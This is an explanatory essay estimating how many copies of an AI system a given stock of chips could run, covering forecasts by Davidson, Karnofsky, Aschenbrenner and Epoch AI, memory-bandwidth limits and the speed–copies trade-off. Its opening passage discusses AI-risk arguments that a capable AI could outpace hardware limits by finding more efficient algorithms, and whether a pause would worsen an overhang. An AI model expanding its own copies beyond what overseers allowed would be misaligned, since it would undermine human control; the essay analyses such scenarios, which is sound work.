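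The comparison shows that efficient intelligence is physically possible, but not that an AI would quickly find a way to achieve it. New chip designs need factories, which take years to build. Better algorithms would run on existing chips, so they are the more immediate concern. In the production-planning benchmark described earlier, human researchers improved algorithms 43,000-fold over fifteen years, roughly a doubling every year. At that rate, hardware that could run only one copy of a system could run about a thousand copies ten years later. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a capable AI to improve algorithms much faster than human researchers do. If they are right, keeping AI at the hardware limit gives little protection, because the AI would find algorithms that let more copies run on the same hardware.

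They also believe that intelligence is probably subject to threshold effects. The change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was gradual at every step but fast by evolutionary standards, and other animals had no chance to adapt to the result. This history supports only the narrow claim that small steps can add up to a change that others can't keep pace with. It is weaker evidence about AI, because people can watch new systems arrive and other animals couldn't do anything similar.

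Another objection is that companies racing to build AI may also increase the supply of chips. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that the company should move quickly to avoid an overhang. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that he then rushed to build far more computing hardware, and they take this as a sign that the argument was an excuse. Whatever his motives, the two policies conflict. Racing prevents an overhang only if the hardware needed by the best systems grows at least as fast as the supply. Building data centres as fast as possible increases the supply, so any system that turns out to need little hardware will have far more machines to run on.

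### What a pause would do

Critics of a pause in AI training use the same reasoning, since chip factories would continue to work in the meantime.

Suppose a pause delays the first system of a given ability by d years, each copy still needs the same amount of hardware, and computing capacity keeps growing by a factor of g each year. The system's owners can then run g^d times as many copies on the first day as they could have without the pause. At Epoch AI's latest figure for g, 2.6, a one-year delay means 2.6 times as many copies and a two-year delay nearly seven times as many. A laboratory that put off its next big training run by six weeks could run about 12% more copies. If agents also kept becoming more efficient to run, so that g was 4.6, the figures would be 4.6 times, about 21 times and 19%.

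These numbers suggest that a short delay hardly matters for an overhang, but a pause of several years might. They probably overstate the effect of a pause by a single company, because its competitors would continue training and might build the first system of that ability at the usual time. The calculation fits a worldwide pause better. Such a pause could discourage spending on new chips, but demand for running existing models might keep the factories busy. A pause that covered chip production as well as training would hold g near one, but it would be much harder to agree on.

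The post *Reflections on making the atomic bomb* argues that pauses are unlikely to make a long-term difference, because hardware, engineering and better algorithms will make AI cheaper to build anyway. A delay might instead let several companies or countries reach similar abilities at about the same time. Their rivalry could be a problem even if none of them had enough hardware for many copies.

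Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on time. They think that working out how to give an AI safe aims will take research that must be done in sequence, and that having more AIs sooner won't speed it up. They doubt that people would learn to build safe systems by dealing with smarter and smarter ones as quickly as possible. Somebody who thinks safety researchers learn mainly from each new generation of systems will worry more about a jump after the pause. Somebody who thinks the research mainly needs time may accept 2.6 times as many copies in return for another year.

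How much a pause gives up also depends on what racing would have achieved. If one copy of the first capable system needs nearly all the world's computers, racing keeps the number of copies near one for a while, and a pause gives that up. But if a copy can run on a tiny fraction of the chips that trained it, racing doesn't keep the number low, so a pause gives up much less.

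## How many copies the training computers could run

A training cluster can train a language model on trillions of tokens in a few months, while one running copy needs to process only a few tokens a second. The cluster can therefore run many copies of the model once training ends.

Processing one token takes about two FLOP, a multiplication and an addition, for each weight the model uses. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation, because the computer also has to work backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each weight. Training requires so much computation overall because it involves so many tokens. GPT-4 was probably trained on something like ten trillion, which would take a person reading eight hours a day at an ordinary pace about 180,000 years to get through.

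For a language model, the fraction H/f (available hardware over running footprint) becomes, in FLOP/s:

copies = F / (c × r)

F is the available computing power, c is the number of FLOP needed to produce one token, and r is the number of tokens each copy has to produce per second.

### Davidson's count for GPT-4

In 2023 Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, used this method to estimate how many copies of GPT-4 OpenAI could run on the computers that had trained it. OpenAI hadn't published the figures he needed, so he started from an outside estimate that training took 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Spread over 115 days, that is about 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

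He then needed to know how much computation the model would use per token when running, which depends on its number of weights. He inferred that number from Chinchilla scaling, a rule that DeepMind researchers published in 2022. Under this rule, a developer with a fixed amount of computation gets the best model by using about twenty tokens of training text per weight. With N weights and 20N tokens, training takes 6 × N × 20N FLOP, or 120N². Setting that equal to 3 × 10^25 gives about 500 billion weights, ten trillion tokens of text and 10^12 FLOP per token when running.

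The cluster could therefore produce about three million tokens a second. Davidson allowed each copy ten, which makes 300,000 copies.

The size of the model turns out not to matter to this result. If D is the number of tokens in the training text and t is the length of the training run in seconds, the cluster's speed is 6ND/t and each copy needs 2N × r, so

copies = 3D / (t × r).

N has cancelled out. A model with ten times the weights needs ten times the cluster to train on the same text in the same time, but each copy also needs ten times the hardware. Only more text, or a shorter training run, increases the number of copies. (This holds for the stage of training in which a model learns to predict text. Later stages complicate it.)

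Davidson assumed that GPT-5 would have ten times as many weights as GPT-4 and ten times as much training text, and that GPT-6 would increase both tenfold again. He estimated that the computers used to train GPT-5 could run three million copies of it, and that those used to train GPT-6 could run thirty million.

A developer can greatly increase the number of copies its training computers could run by training a small model on a lot of text, as Meta did with Llama 3 70B. Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens, over two hundred per weight, using a cluster of about 24,000 GPUs. If each GPU could produce 2,000 tokens a second for a batch of users, and each copy needed 30 tokens a second, the cluster could run about 1.6 million copies.

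These counts are rough even for existing models. According to a widely repeated report, GPT-4 has about 1.76 trillion weights but uses perhaps a tenth of them for each token. If its training took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP over 100 days, the training cluster could run about 700,000 copies at ten tokens a second, or about 70,000 if every token used all the weights.

The formula also tends to overestimate the number of copies, because it counts only arithmetic. To produce a token, a chip has to fetch the weights from memory, and it is often idle while it waits for them. A cluster that kept its chips busy during training may therefore do much less arithmetic per second when it runs copies. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index of inference hardware that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s.

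### How many tokens make a worker

Davidson meant ten tokens a second as a generous allowance for everything a person writes, says and thinks. (He also gave the figure as ten words a second, or about 13 tokens.) Dividing the same three million tokens a second by other measures of human output gives quite different numbers of copies.

| Measure of one person's output | Tokens per second | Copies of GPT-4 on its training cluster |
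|---|---|---|
| Typing, at 52 words a minute | 1.16 | 2.6 million |
| Inner speech, at 100 tokens a minute | 1.67 | 1.8 million |
| Reading, at 238 words a minute | 5.3 | 570,000 |
| Thinking, at 380 words a minute | 8.4 | 355,000 |
| Writing, speaking and thinking, at 10 words a second | 13.3 | 225,000 |

The estimated number of copies changes by a factor of more than eleven depending on whether the model's output is compared with human typing speed or thinking speed. Typing speed covers only finished text, although most of the tokens a reasoning model produces are working notes. Using thinking speed requires assuming that a token of GPT-4's output is equivalent to three quarters of a word in a person's head.

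For this reason, it helps to distinguish copies from human-equivalents. The number of copies that fit depends on the hardware. A human-equivalent is the amount of AI output that matches one worker's output on tasks the AI can do. A copy that works three times as fast as a person over the same hours counts as three human-equivalents. A copy that works at human speed also counts as three if it runs day and night, because a person works only about eight hours a day.

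### What larger models would do to the count

Forecasts for later systems depend heavily on how the compute needed per token changes as models grow. A training run of 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP, about the largest that Epoch AI thought developers could manage by 2030, would take 100 days on a cluster with 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP/s, equal to 22 million H100s at full speed. The table shows how many copies that cluster could run under four assumptions.

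| Assumption about running the 2030 system | Copies at 13.3 tokens a second | Copies at 1.16 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per token rises in proportion to training computation, starting from GPT-3 | 8,000 | 90,000 |
| Cost per token rises with the square root of training computation (Chinchilla scaling) | 21 million | 240 million |
| Cost per token stays at Davidson's figure for GPT-4 | 1.6 billion | 19 billion |
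| Each copy needs as much computing power as a human brain, about 10^15 FLOP/s | 22 million | 22 million |

The top row is hard to believe. The computation per token can rise that fast only if developers put all the extra training computation into more weights and none into more text, which they have had no reason to do. The third row holds only if researchers reduce the computation per token as fast as extra weights increase it.

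The brain figure comes from a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, in which Joe Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. The figure agrees with the square-root row by coincidence, since the two calculations share almost nothing except the cluster.

A different calculation also gives a result close to the square-root row. One estimate is that an H100 running GPT-4 produces about 256 tokens a second, allowing for time spent waiting for memory. A model with a hundred times as many weights might produce 2.56. A company with 100 million H100-equivalents, several times the cluster in the table, could then run between 20 million and 225 million copies. Better memory might triple those numbers.

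Forecasts that start from today's methods usually give tens or hundreds of millions of copies around 2030, but changing one assumption can move the result to thousands or billions.

### The forecasts of millions

Holden Karnofsky made one of the earlier forecasts in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes. He took his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates the computation needed for human-level AI, partly by comparison with the brain. He assumed that the system would take 10^30 FLOP to train and 10^14 FLOP/s to run. At that rate, the computation used for training could run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or roughly 300 million years. It could therefore run several hundred million copies for about a year each, a number equal to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

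This figure is a total amount of work, and the number of copies that can run at once depends on the size of the cluster. If training took 100 days, the same cluster could run about 1.2 billion copies at once, and they would do that much work in another 100 days.

Karnofsky assumed that running the system would take a tenth of the computation in Cotra's central estimate. The central estimate would give about 30 million copy-years from the same training run. The bigger uncertainty is that no one had built a system whose training took so much more computation than running it. By Davidson's figures, GPT-4's training computation would be enough for only about 95,000 copy-years, some 3,000 times less than for Karnofsky's system. The gap should widen as systems grow, but Karnofsky's depends on a figure for running the system that he took from estimates of the brain.

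Davidson's own report on the speed of AI progress gives an even more extreme example, in which human-level AI takes 10^36 FLOP to train and 10^16 FLOP/s to run, and training it uses a tenth of the world's computation that year. Another tenth would run about three trillion copies doing AI research. In *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, Cotra and Piper similarly expect a single laboratory to multiply its workforce 100,000-fold once it has an AI that can fully replace its staff.

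Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, used market prices to reach a similar figure in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), part of his series *Situational Awareness*. He expected the leading companies to have the equivalent of tens of millions of A100s, the generation of chip before the H100, by 2027. An A100 rented for about a dollar an hour, and a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens from GPT-4 Turbo at OpenAI's price of about three cents per thousand. At 33,000 tokens per chip per hour, thirty million chips would produce about a trillion tokens an hour. He assumed that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, so the chips could run roughly 200 million human-equivalents. Setting half the chips aside for experiments left 100 million automated researchers working day and night.

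Aschenbrenner's estimate assumes that future models will cost no more per token than GPT-4 Turbo. His evidence was that in 2024 OpenAI charged less for GPT-4 than it had for GPT-3 at its release, although GPT-4 was far more capable. He acknowledged that the systems would use more tokens to think, but said his figure of 100 tokens a minute already allowed for this. That is true only if an AI researcher can do an hour's work with about 6,000 tokens.

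Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in a 2024 essay that the resources used to train a powerful AI could run "millions of instances" of it, and that this fitted the cluster sizes expected by about 2027. He repeated the passage in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), but didn't publish a calculation of the number of instances. Each would work at 10 to 100 times human speed, so together they could do the work of tens or hundreds of millions of people. The newer essay also describes a hypothetical country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, but this is an illustration for a national security adviser, not an estimate. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that a leading company would run about a million very fast copies on 6% of its computing power.

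Most of these forecasts assume that a developer will train a digital AI researcher on a large cluster and then use the same cluster to run millions of copies. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* finds this assumption odd, with good reason. A developer that wants its copies to build a better AI will need chips for their experiments and for the next training run, so it can't use the whole cluster to run copies. Reserving half the chips, as Aschenbrenner did, only halves the number of copies. The loss could be much bigger if the copies sit idle while they wait for experiments to finish.

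A developer that rented its training computers must pay again to run copies on them, though it can probably raise the money once investors see the system work.

### Epoch AI's count for OpenAI

In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) asked how many human-equivalents OpenAI could put to work on the tasks that an existing system, GPT-5, could do, using the chips OpenAI already had for inference.

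Denain and colleagues estimated from press reports that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used about 44% of them, or 480,000, to run models. Those chips would perform around 10^25 FLOP a day if they reached 5 to 30% of their full speed. The group guessed that GPT-5 used between 50 billion and 300 billion weights per token, at two FLOP each, which gives between 10 trillion and 100 trillion tokens a day.

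This estimate was checked against usage. ChatGPT was probably sending about four billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens a message, plus a quarter as many tokens for business customers who use OpenAI's models through their own software, the total is about 20 trillion tokens a day. A mixture of the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion. Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or about 32 trillion a day, so the estimate is at least a plausible size.

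A person thinking at 380 words a minute produces about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so 19 trillion tokens would make about 80 million human-equivalents. But this assumes that a GPT-5 token accomplishes as much as a human one. Denain and colleagues therefore also used results from METR, an organisation that tests which tasks AI systems can finish and how long the same tasks take people. GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day's work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which gives between 2.4 million and 24 million human-equivalents.

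Neither exchange rate is right for all work, because GPT-5 needs far more tokens than a person to debug a program and far fewer to translate a document. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 7 million human-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch AI pointed out that the median is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, which has 2.1 million people.

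A count based on the brain's computation is much lower. 10^25 FLOP per day is about 10^20 FLOP/s, enough for only about 100,000 brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each. Running around the clock, they would do the work of about 300,000 people on eight-hour days, which is still below the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. The two methods disagree because GPT-5 uses a few hundred times less computation to produce a token than the brain would use, on this estimate, to think one. Perhaps the brain's computation is a poor guide to what thinking requires, or perhaps a GPT-5 token accomplishes much less than the human thought it is counted as equal to. The METR results suggest that the second explanation is partly true.

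Milkweed's *Compute as People* estimates that an H100 can do an hour of expert human work in half an hour, on tasks that models can already solve. At that rate, 480,000 H100-equivalents running all day would do the work of about 2.9 million people working eight hours a day, which is inside the interval.

Davidson expected GPT-5 to use about 10^13 FLOP per token, ten times his figure for GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that it uses between 10^11 and 6 × 10^11, which is less than he had assumed for GPT-4. Aschenbrenner's guess that compute per token wouldn't rise was closer, and if anything too cautious.

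But his estimate of 6,000 tokens for an hour's work was much too low. GPT-5 used between 17 and 170 times as many on METR's software tasks. At those rates, the half of the chips he set aside for researchers would run between 500,000 and 5 million human-equivalents instead of 100 million. Since 2024, developers have reduced the computing needed for each token, but they have also built models that use many more tokens, which has the opposite effect on the number of copies.

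### A task that takes a hundred times as many tokens

The number of human-equivalents is inversely proportional to the number of tokens a task requires. If a model can do a difficult job only by making many attempts, checking them and correcting its mistakes, it might need a hundred times as many tokens as the forecaster assumed. The computers could still run the same number of copies, but it would take a hundred of them to do the work expected of one.

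| Count | Human-equivalents as published | With 100 times the tokens | With 10,000 times the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, GPT-4 on its training cluster | 300,000 | 3,000 | 30 |
| Denain and colleagues, GPT-5 on OpenAI's inference chips | 7 million | 70,000 | 700 |
| Aschenbrenner, automated researchers in about 2027 | 100 million | 1 million | 10,000 |

Epoch AI put the total staff of the frontier laboratories in 2025 at about 10,000, not all of them researchers. With a hundredfold penalty, OpenAI could still run about 70,000 human-equivalents, seven times that number. A penalty of about 700 would reduce the count to about 10,000, as would a penalty of 40 if the number of copies is at the low end of Epoch AI's interval.

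A hundredfold penalty is plausible, since it is within the range that Villalobos and Atkinson found when a developer makes up for less training with more computation per task.

The cost would rise by the same factor. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do an hour of debugging for $1 to $10, at $10 per million tokens, while a software engineer would be paid $50 to $100 for the same work. With a hundred times as many tokens, the job would cost $100 to $1,000, and most companies would rather pay the engineer. But the extra cost may not last. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. At that pace, the cost of the same job would fall a hundredfold in less than two years.

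### Counts made in 2026

OpenAI has since disclosed the power capacity of its data centres, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If OpenAI still used 44% of them to run models, and nothing else had changed, the October 2025 method would give about 11 million human-equivalents. But cheaper tokens and better models have changed the other inputs. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that AI's "cognitive labour", which includes improvements in the models, is growing more than twentyfold a year.

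A blog post from March 2026, *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, estimates how many AI agents the world's chips could run. It assumes there are about 6 million H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory, and that 60% of them run models. A machine with eight of these chips produces about 3,000 tokens a second at peak and about half that in normal service, because a cloud company must keep capacity in reserve for busy periods. In normal service, one machine can therefore run 15 agents that each produce 100 tokens a second without pausing, and all the chips assigned to running models can support about 6.8 million such agents.

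The post checks this in two other ways. AI companies' combined revenue of about $90 billion a year would pay for between 5 million and 9 million agents at the prices of the leading models. The roughly 10 gigawatts of electricity available for running language models could support about 15 million, so chips limit the number of agents before power does. Revenue is a limited check, since current spending depends on demand as well as on the hardware.

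An agent that works an eight-hour day at 100 tokens a second produces 2.9 million tokens, in the middle of the range Epoch AI took from METR's tests. Forecasters now allow about ten times as many tokens per worker as Davidson did, because they can see how many tokens working agents use.

In October 2026 Epoch AI published a much larger figure by Jason Li, based on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, tests of how many requests chips can serve, and the cost of an hour of an agent's work. High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory that AI chips need. Only a few companies make it, and a long-running agent takes up a lot of it. Li estimated that the chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once with frontier models. With efficient open models, whose weights anyone can download, the number would be in the billions.

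According to the newsletter that accompanied this estimate, there could be more AI agents than workers in the United States. Li's range is 5 to 25 times the blog post's figure, but the blog post counts the chips that existed in early 2026, while Li's estimate includes almost two more years of production. Both cover every company in the world, so they are of little use for estimating how many copies one laboratory could run of a system that nobody else had.

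### Tasks outside the count

All of these conversions come from tasks that the models can already do. Milkweed's half-hour of H100 time applies only to those tasks, and METR's token counts come from software work that GPT-5 could finish. When Denain and colleagues wrote that OpenAI could deploy 7 million digital workers, they didn't mean that it could do the jobs of 7 million people. People could do many things that GPT-5 couldn't do with any amount of inference or any number of copies.

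AI research is a good example, because many of the forecasts are about automated researchers. In October 2026 Epoch AI published an assessment that AI could "not yet" automate AI research and development. A laboratory might therefore have enough copies to do the programming of several million people, but still be unable to automate other parts of research. If those parts are small and people can do them quickly, the count is still a fair guide to how much work the copies can take on. Otherwise, most of the copies will be waiting for people to finish those parts.

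The count can also understate how many people's work the agents could do, even on tasks the models do well. The March 2026 blog post estimates that agents produce 10 to 100 times as much code and written material as a person working without AI, so its 6.8 million agents would equal 68 million to 680 million people at that kind of work. For tasks that involve clicking through ordinary office software, it puts an agent at or below the level of one person, because agents succeeded about as often as people but took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps. At those tasks, the same agents would equal at most 6.8 million people.

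The average over all tasks will also change as models improve. When a model first becomes able to do a harder task, it usually uses many tokens and fails often, so the task enters the average with few human-equivalents per unit of computing. Meanwhile, the model needs less computing for the tasks it could already do. A single figure for human-equivalents mixes the two kinds of task. For a first human-level system, the figure for the hardest tasks matters most, but it has the least evidence.

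## Dividing the same chips between more copies and faster copies

The formula for counting copies treats a cluster's output as a fixed number of tokens per second that the owner can divide among copies in any way, so halving each copy's speed allows twice as many to run. On real chips, making each copy much faster usually lowers the total number of tokens per second, and the loss can be more than tenfold.

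### Waiting for memory

To produce a token, a chip has to move the weights and each copy's record of earlier text from its fast memory to its arithmetic circuits. Its memory bandwidth is the amount of data it can move this way per second.

The worked example in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) is a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot. The rack's memory holds 13.4 terabytes and can move 576 terabytes per second. At half a byte each, the weights take up 500 gigabytes, so loading them all once takes about 0.87 milliseconds. Epoch AI estimates how long each step takes with a simple formula:

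time = max(computing time, data-moving time)

The step lasts as long as the slower of two operations, loading the weights and computing with them. This approximation works because one usually takes much longer than the other, and because the chips can load the weights for the model's next layer while they compute the current one.

Suppose a copy receives a prompt of 8,000 tokens and writes a reply of 1,000. The model can process the whole prompt at once, so the rack loads the weights once for all 8,000 tokens. The arithmetic takes about a millisecond per copy. With more than a few copies, the total takes far longer than loading the weights, so arithmetic limits how fast the rack can process prompts.

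Writing is different because each token depends on the one before, so the rack has to load the weights again for every token. Over a thousand-token reply, this takes 868 milliseconds in total, however many copies the rack is serving. For every token, the rack must also load each copy's record, which averages about 280 megabytes here and adds half a millisecond per copy over the whole reply. The arithmetic takes less time than the loading, so data movement limits how fast a model writes.

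Batching lets copies share the time spent loading the weights, so 500 copies can share the 868 milliseconds of loading that one copy alone would need for its reply. Operators also use the idle arithmetic circuits to read the next batch's prompts while the current batch is writing. Epoch AI calculated that with both methods, adding copies raises the rack's total output until about 870 copies share it. After that the circuits are always busy, and another copy only slows down the rest. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, typical for coding agents, the limit is about 130 copies.

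Real racks fall short of these figures. Epoch AI compared its calculations with 111 test runs and found that the chips achieved about 65% of their advertised arithmetic speed and 30% of their advertised bandwidth. Each step also had a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds, partly from communication between chips. With these corrections, the formula gives roughly the following results for 8,000-token prompts.

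| Copies sharing the rack | Tokens per second for each copy | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 125 | 12,000 |
| 1,000 | 105 | 105,000 |
| 5,000 | 60 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 36 | 360,000 |

Going from 10,000 copies to 1,000 makes each one about three times as fast and loses about 70% of the rack's output. Going down to 100 loses most of the remaining output and adds almost no speed, because each step still includes the fixed delay and the loading of the weights. A very small batch may do a little better, because Kimi K2.6 uses only some of its weights for each token and the chips can skip those that no copy needs. In May 2026 several leading models ran at about 30 to 60 tokens a second in ordinary service, which is close to the bottom of the table but still several times faster than a person thinks.

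Operators can raise all these speeds with speculative decoding. A small model predicts the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one step and keeps those that match its own predictions. Because the chips produce several tokens each time they load the weights, each copy writes about three times as fast, and the number of copies stays the same. On these figures, a copy of Kimi K2.6 could reach nearly 400 tokens a second on an almost empty rack.

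Memory separately limits the number of copies. After loading the weights, the rack has about 12.9 terabytes left for records. That is room for about 46,000 copies at 280 megabytes each, far more than anyone would want to run at once, since they would be very slow. But a copy that has processed 128,000 tokens has a record of about 4.5 gigabytes, and fewer than 3,000 of those fit. Longer records also slow the rack, which has to load them for every token. Epoch AI estimated that all the world's chips of this generation could write 20 billion tokens a second after 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million after 128,000-token prompts. A forecast based on short conversations could therefore overstate by about fortyfold how much work the same chips would do running agents on long tasks.

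### A thousand chips in two arrangements

The other way to speed up a copy is to spread the weights over more chips. If ten chips each hold a tenth of the weights, they can all load their shares at once, in about a tenth of the time. But the chips have to exchange partial results as the computation moves through the model's layers. Adding chips doesn't shorten this exchange, so at some point it takes up most of each step.

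Romeo Dean's compute forecast for AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, includes an example that uses both methods. Dean imagined a chip that a leading AI company might design for itself by 2027, which would have 17.8 terabytes of memory, move 720 terabytes per second and cost about $600,000 to own. In the example, the company has a thousand of these chips and a model whose 10 trillion weights take up 5 terabytes.

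To run as many copies as possible, the company loads the whole model onto every chip. After setting some memory aside for other purposes, each chip has 11 terabytes left for records, enough for 440 copies at about 25 gigabytes each, so the thousand chips run 440,000 copies. To produce one token for each of its copies, a chip has to move 16 terabytes, 5 of weights and 11 of records, which it can do 45 times a second.

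To run copies as fast as possible, the company spreads each model over ten chips and gives it a batch of only ten copies, so there are now a hundred loaded models and 1,000 copies. Each step moves about 5.3 terabytes, and ten chips together can do that about 1,350 times a second.

The fast arrangement runs each copy 30 times as fast as the slow one, but total output falls about 15-fold, from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million. Nearly all of that loss comes from the smaller batch. In the slow arrangement, 440 copies share each loading of the weights, so generating one token requires moving about 36 gigabytes of data. In the fast arrangement, only ten copies share each loading, so a token requires moving about 530 gigabytes.

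Spreading the model over ten chips loses nothing in this calculation, because Dean assumed the connections between chips would be fast enough. We can use his numbers to work out some arrangements between the two.

| Chips per loaded model | Copies per loaded model | Copies in total | Tokens per second for each | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 440 | 440,000 | 45 | 20 million |
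| 1 | 10 | 10,000 | 137 | 1.4 million |
| 10 | 440 | 44,000 | 450 | 20 million |
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million |

In the calculation, the third arrangement makes copies ten times as fast without losing any output. But the calculation leaves out communication between chips, which affects whether a company could build such a system. Dean gave the model 250 layers, so at 1,350 tokens a second the chips have about 3 microseconds per layer to load the weights, do the arithmetic and exchange results. The whole step lasts 0.74 milliseconds, while Epoch AI measured a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds on current racks. Producing several tokens per step would help, but 1,350 tokens a second for a model that size would need hardware with much shorter delays.

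The total for the slow arrangement may also be too high, because Dean counted only data movement. A model with 10 trillion weights needs about 2 × 10^13 FLOP per token, so producing 20 million tokens a second would take 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s. He rated his thousand chips as equal to 100,000 H100s, which perform about 10^20 FLOP/s. If computing were the limit, the slow arrangement would produce only about 5 million tokens a second, and the fast one would produce about a quarter as much, instead of a fifteenth. The slow arrangement could still reach 20 million if the chips can calculate with four-bit numbers, which Nvidia's current chips do about four times as fast, but they would have to work at full speed all the time.

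A fast copy also uses a whole $600,000 chip, while a slow copy of the same model uses about $1,400 worth of hardware. The number of copies a company can run on the day its system first works therefore depends partly on how fast it wants them to be, and a forecast of that number is incomplete without a speed.

### The forecast for late 2027

Dean expected the leading company to choose something between the two extremes. In his table for the last quarter of 2027, the company runs its AI researchers on the equivalent of 10,000 of the chips, which support 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second. He assumed that better algorithms would by then have shrunk the best model from 10 trillion weights to 2 trillion.

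The million copies mentioned earlier come from the summary of the same forecast. Each runs at 50 times human thinking speed, which Dean put at 500 words, or about 670 tokens, a second. The summary has more copies than the table and each is faster, so the two can't be points on the same trade-off. In total, the summary implies about 2.6 times as many tokens as the table.

The table's figures fit the hardware better than the summary's. If each copy's record is 25 gigabytes, as in the worked example, loading the records for 600,000 copies 430 times a second takes about 90% of the bandwidth of 10,000 chips. The summary's figures would need more than twice the bandwidth the chips have. A smaller model would probably have smaller records, so the summary's figures aren't impossible. But the more detailed calculation gives 600,000 copies, each running more slowly than the million in the summary.

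### What speed costs in 2026

AI companies now sell the same trade-off to their customers. According to Anthropic's guide for programmers, Claude's fast mode runs the same model in a configuration that favors speed over cost, so the quality of the answers doesn't change. Anthropic advertises up to 2.5 times the usual speed.

The price of fast output has fallen quickly. Fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 cost $150 per million output tokens, six times the standard $25, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. The fast rate for the later Claude Opus 5.5 is $40, according to Anthropic's *Fast mode*.

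OpenAI sells a wider range. Its price list, OpenAI's *Flagship models*, gives these rates for a million output tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra:

| Service | Price |
|---|---|
| Batch, for work that can wait | $20 |
| Standard | $40 |
| Fast | $80 |
| Ultrafast, until the end of February 2027 | $120 |
| Ultrafast, from March 2027 | $240 |

The most expensive token costs twelve times as much as the cheapest, and the same model produces both. According to OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers*, the Fast service ran an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, up to 2.5 times as fast as the standard service, and OpenAI guaranteed large customers more than 80 tokens a second.

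OpenAI first offered Ultrafast mode in August 2026, on chips made by Cerebras. It runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, 14 times the standard speed, according to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026). Cerebras's own announcement, *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026), puts this at five times the speed of Claude Opus 4.8 in fast mode.

A Cerebras chip takes up a whole silicon wafer, the disc from which manufacturers normally cut many separate chips. Its memory is on the chip itself, next to the arithmetic circuits. AI 2027's forecast lists the current version with a memory bandwidth of 21,000 terabytes per second, about 5,800 times that of an H100, but only 44 gigabytes of memory, about half as much as an H100. The chip can therefore load weights extremely quickly but has very little room to store them. Dean put the cost of owning one at $2 million to $3 million.

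The weights of Kimi K2.6 would nearly fill twelve of these wafers, which would cost $24 million to $36 million. About 28 gigabytes would be left for records, enough for about a hundred copies with 8,000-token prompts, compared with 46,000 on the Nvidia rack. Operators may be able to store some of the records elsewhere, but a company that wants to run many copies at once would not buy these chips for that purpose. OpenAI at first gave Ultrafast to a small group of customers and planned to expand access as capacity grew.

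Ordinary chips can also run quite fast. In October 2026 OpenAI launched Ultrafast for GPT-6 Astra on Nvidia's standard Blackwell chips, at up to eight times the standard speed, according to a post on Nvidia's blog (Harris 2026, *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*). If the standard speed is in the usual range of 30 to 60 tokens a second, Ultrafast reaches 240 to 480. OpenAI charges $300 per million output tokens for Ultrafast, six times the standard $50.

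So a customer pays six times as much per token for up to eight times the speed, a milder trade-off than the 15-fold loss for a 30-fold gain in Dean's example. Prices are only a rough guide to how much output the chips lose, since companies also charge what customers will pay and run promotions. But better software has clearly helped. Harris quotes an OpenAI executive who credits the company's internal models with improving the software that runs GPT-6 Astra on Nvidia's chips. A laboratory with a capable new system could similarly use it to get faster copies, or more of them, from chips it already has.

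### When speed is worth the loss

Many slow copies are better than fewer fast ones for work that splits into independent pieces. Suppose the company in Dean's example has ten million short reports to write, each 1,000 tokens long. The 440,000 slow copies finish in about eight minutes, while the 1,000 fast ones need two hours. If the job is instead a single chain of ten million tokens, where each part depends on the one before, a slow copy takes more than two and a half days, and the other 439,999 can't speed it up. A fast copy finishes in two hours. It is less clear how much real work resembles the chain. Dean expected companies to shift somewhat towards faster copies in 2028, as additional copies bring diminishing gains.

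Speed also matters when somebody is waiting. If a programmer watches an agent write 100,000 tokens while it fixes a bug, the wait is 33 minutes at 50 tokens a second and 13 minutes at 125. On GPT-6.2 Astra, the output would cost $4 at the standard rate and $8 at the fast one. The 20 minutes saved are worth roughly $17 to $33 of the programmer's time, so the extra $4 is well spent. If the agent works overnight while the programmer sleeps, the extra $4 is probably wasted. Anthropic similarly recommends fast mode for live debugging and tight deadlines, and standard speed for long tasks that agents do alone.

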